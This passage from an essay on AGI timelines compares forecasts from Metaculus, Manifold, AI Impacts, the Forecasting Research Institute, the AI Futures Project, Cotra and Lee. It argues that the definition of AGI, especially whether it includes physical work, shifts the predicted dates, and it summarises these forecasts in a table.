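Binder and *The industrial explosion* agree on roughly annual doubling, but this is limited evidence because both assume that AI has already taken over cognitive work and can run the robots, which is much of what Lee doubts. Binder responds to some other objections in Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He says that his headline result holds even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for countries to choose slow growth. With annual doubling, a two-year lead would give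 one country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. This would give governments a powerful incentive to pursue fast growth, but only if they believe it is possible.

It is also unclear how much growth self-sufficiency requires. The economy already has far more mines and power stations than today's AI systems use, so machines might only have to take over part of it. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient economy could be, or how many robots it would need.

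### How the definition changes the date

Forecasts of "AGI" often disagree partly because they are about different events. Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus seem to show how much difference a physical condition makes. One, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, covers a system that can pass a set of tests on a computer, including a conversation test and a video game, and has no robotics requirement.

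The companion question sets a harder standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of that question, gives the first part of its criteria. A single software system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try to tell it from a human. It must also meet a physical criterion by being able to assemble a detailed model car, given suitable robotic equipment and written instructions.

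In Metaculus's list of July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Robotics may account for only part of this four-year gap, because the general system must also pass a harder conversation test and show expert knowledge and programming skill. Some forecasters also answered only one of the two questions. A system that could assemble a model car from a kit would still be a long way from making the kit, the robot arm or the chips that controlled it.

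The forecasts also move for reasons that have little to do with definitions. The estimate for the weaker question (Anthony, 2020) was December 2026 when about 1,550 people had answered, and October 2027 when about 1,700 had. It moved later while AI models were improving rapidly. One possible reason is that somebody has to run the required tests on a single system, and AI companies have little interest in some of them. The forecast for the general system has been steadier. It was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026.

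AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found a much larger gap between the answers to two almost identical-sounding questions. In its 2023 survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" meant the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a difference of 69 years.

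Different researchers answered the two questions behind this gap, and those who had to think about whole occupations probably imagined more obstacles. The extra time needed for physical work can't explain the gap, because "every task" already includes plumbing and mining. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly all jobs. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap either, because the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether companies would adopt it.

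People sometimes use the later date, 2116, as a forecast of AGI. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites it to show that AI experts are more cautious than the heads of AI companies. The experts may well be more cautious, but 2116 is a poor measure of their caution because the same survey gave 2047 for a very similar achievement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. An AI could meet this standard while people did all the repairs, yet these dates are more than ten years later than Cotra's for machines that need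 no people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an even narrower cognitive milestone called the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group reports that one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

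| Forecast | Event | Physical condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI replaces software engineers | None | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | Assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI population | The whole production chain | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task | All physical tasks | 2047 |
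| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | Little or none | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI population | The whole production chain | In about 50 years |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation | All physical occupations | 2116 |

The forecast dates don't get steadily later as the physical condition gets stricter. Cotra and Lee use the same definition, but their forecasts are about 40 years apart, roughly ten times the gap between the Metaculus questions. Who makes the forecast evidently matters at least as much as whether it includes physical work.

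To isolate the effect of the physical requirement, researchers would have to ask the same people for two dates, changing only that condition. They could ask when AI will be able to do every cognitive task as well as a skilled professional, and then how much longer it will take before such AI systems could maintain and replace all their hardware if people vanished. A separate question about adoption would also help, because some forecasters may expect capable robots soon but doubt that companies will use them throughout industries such as mining.
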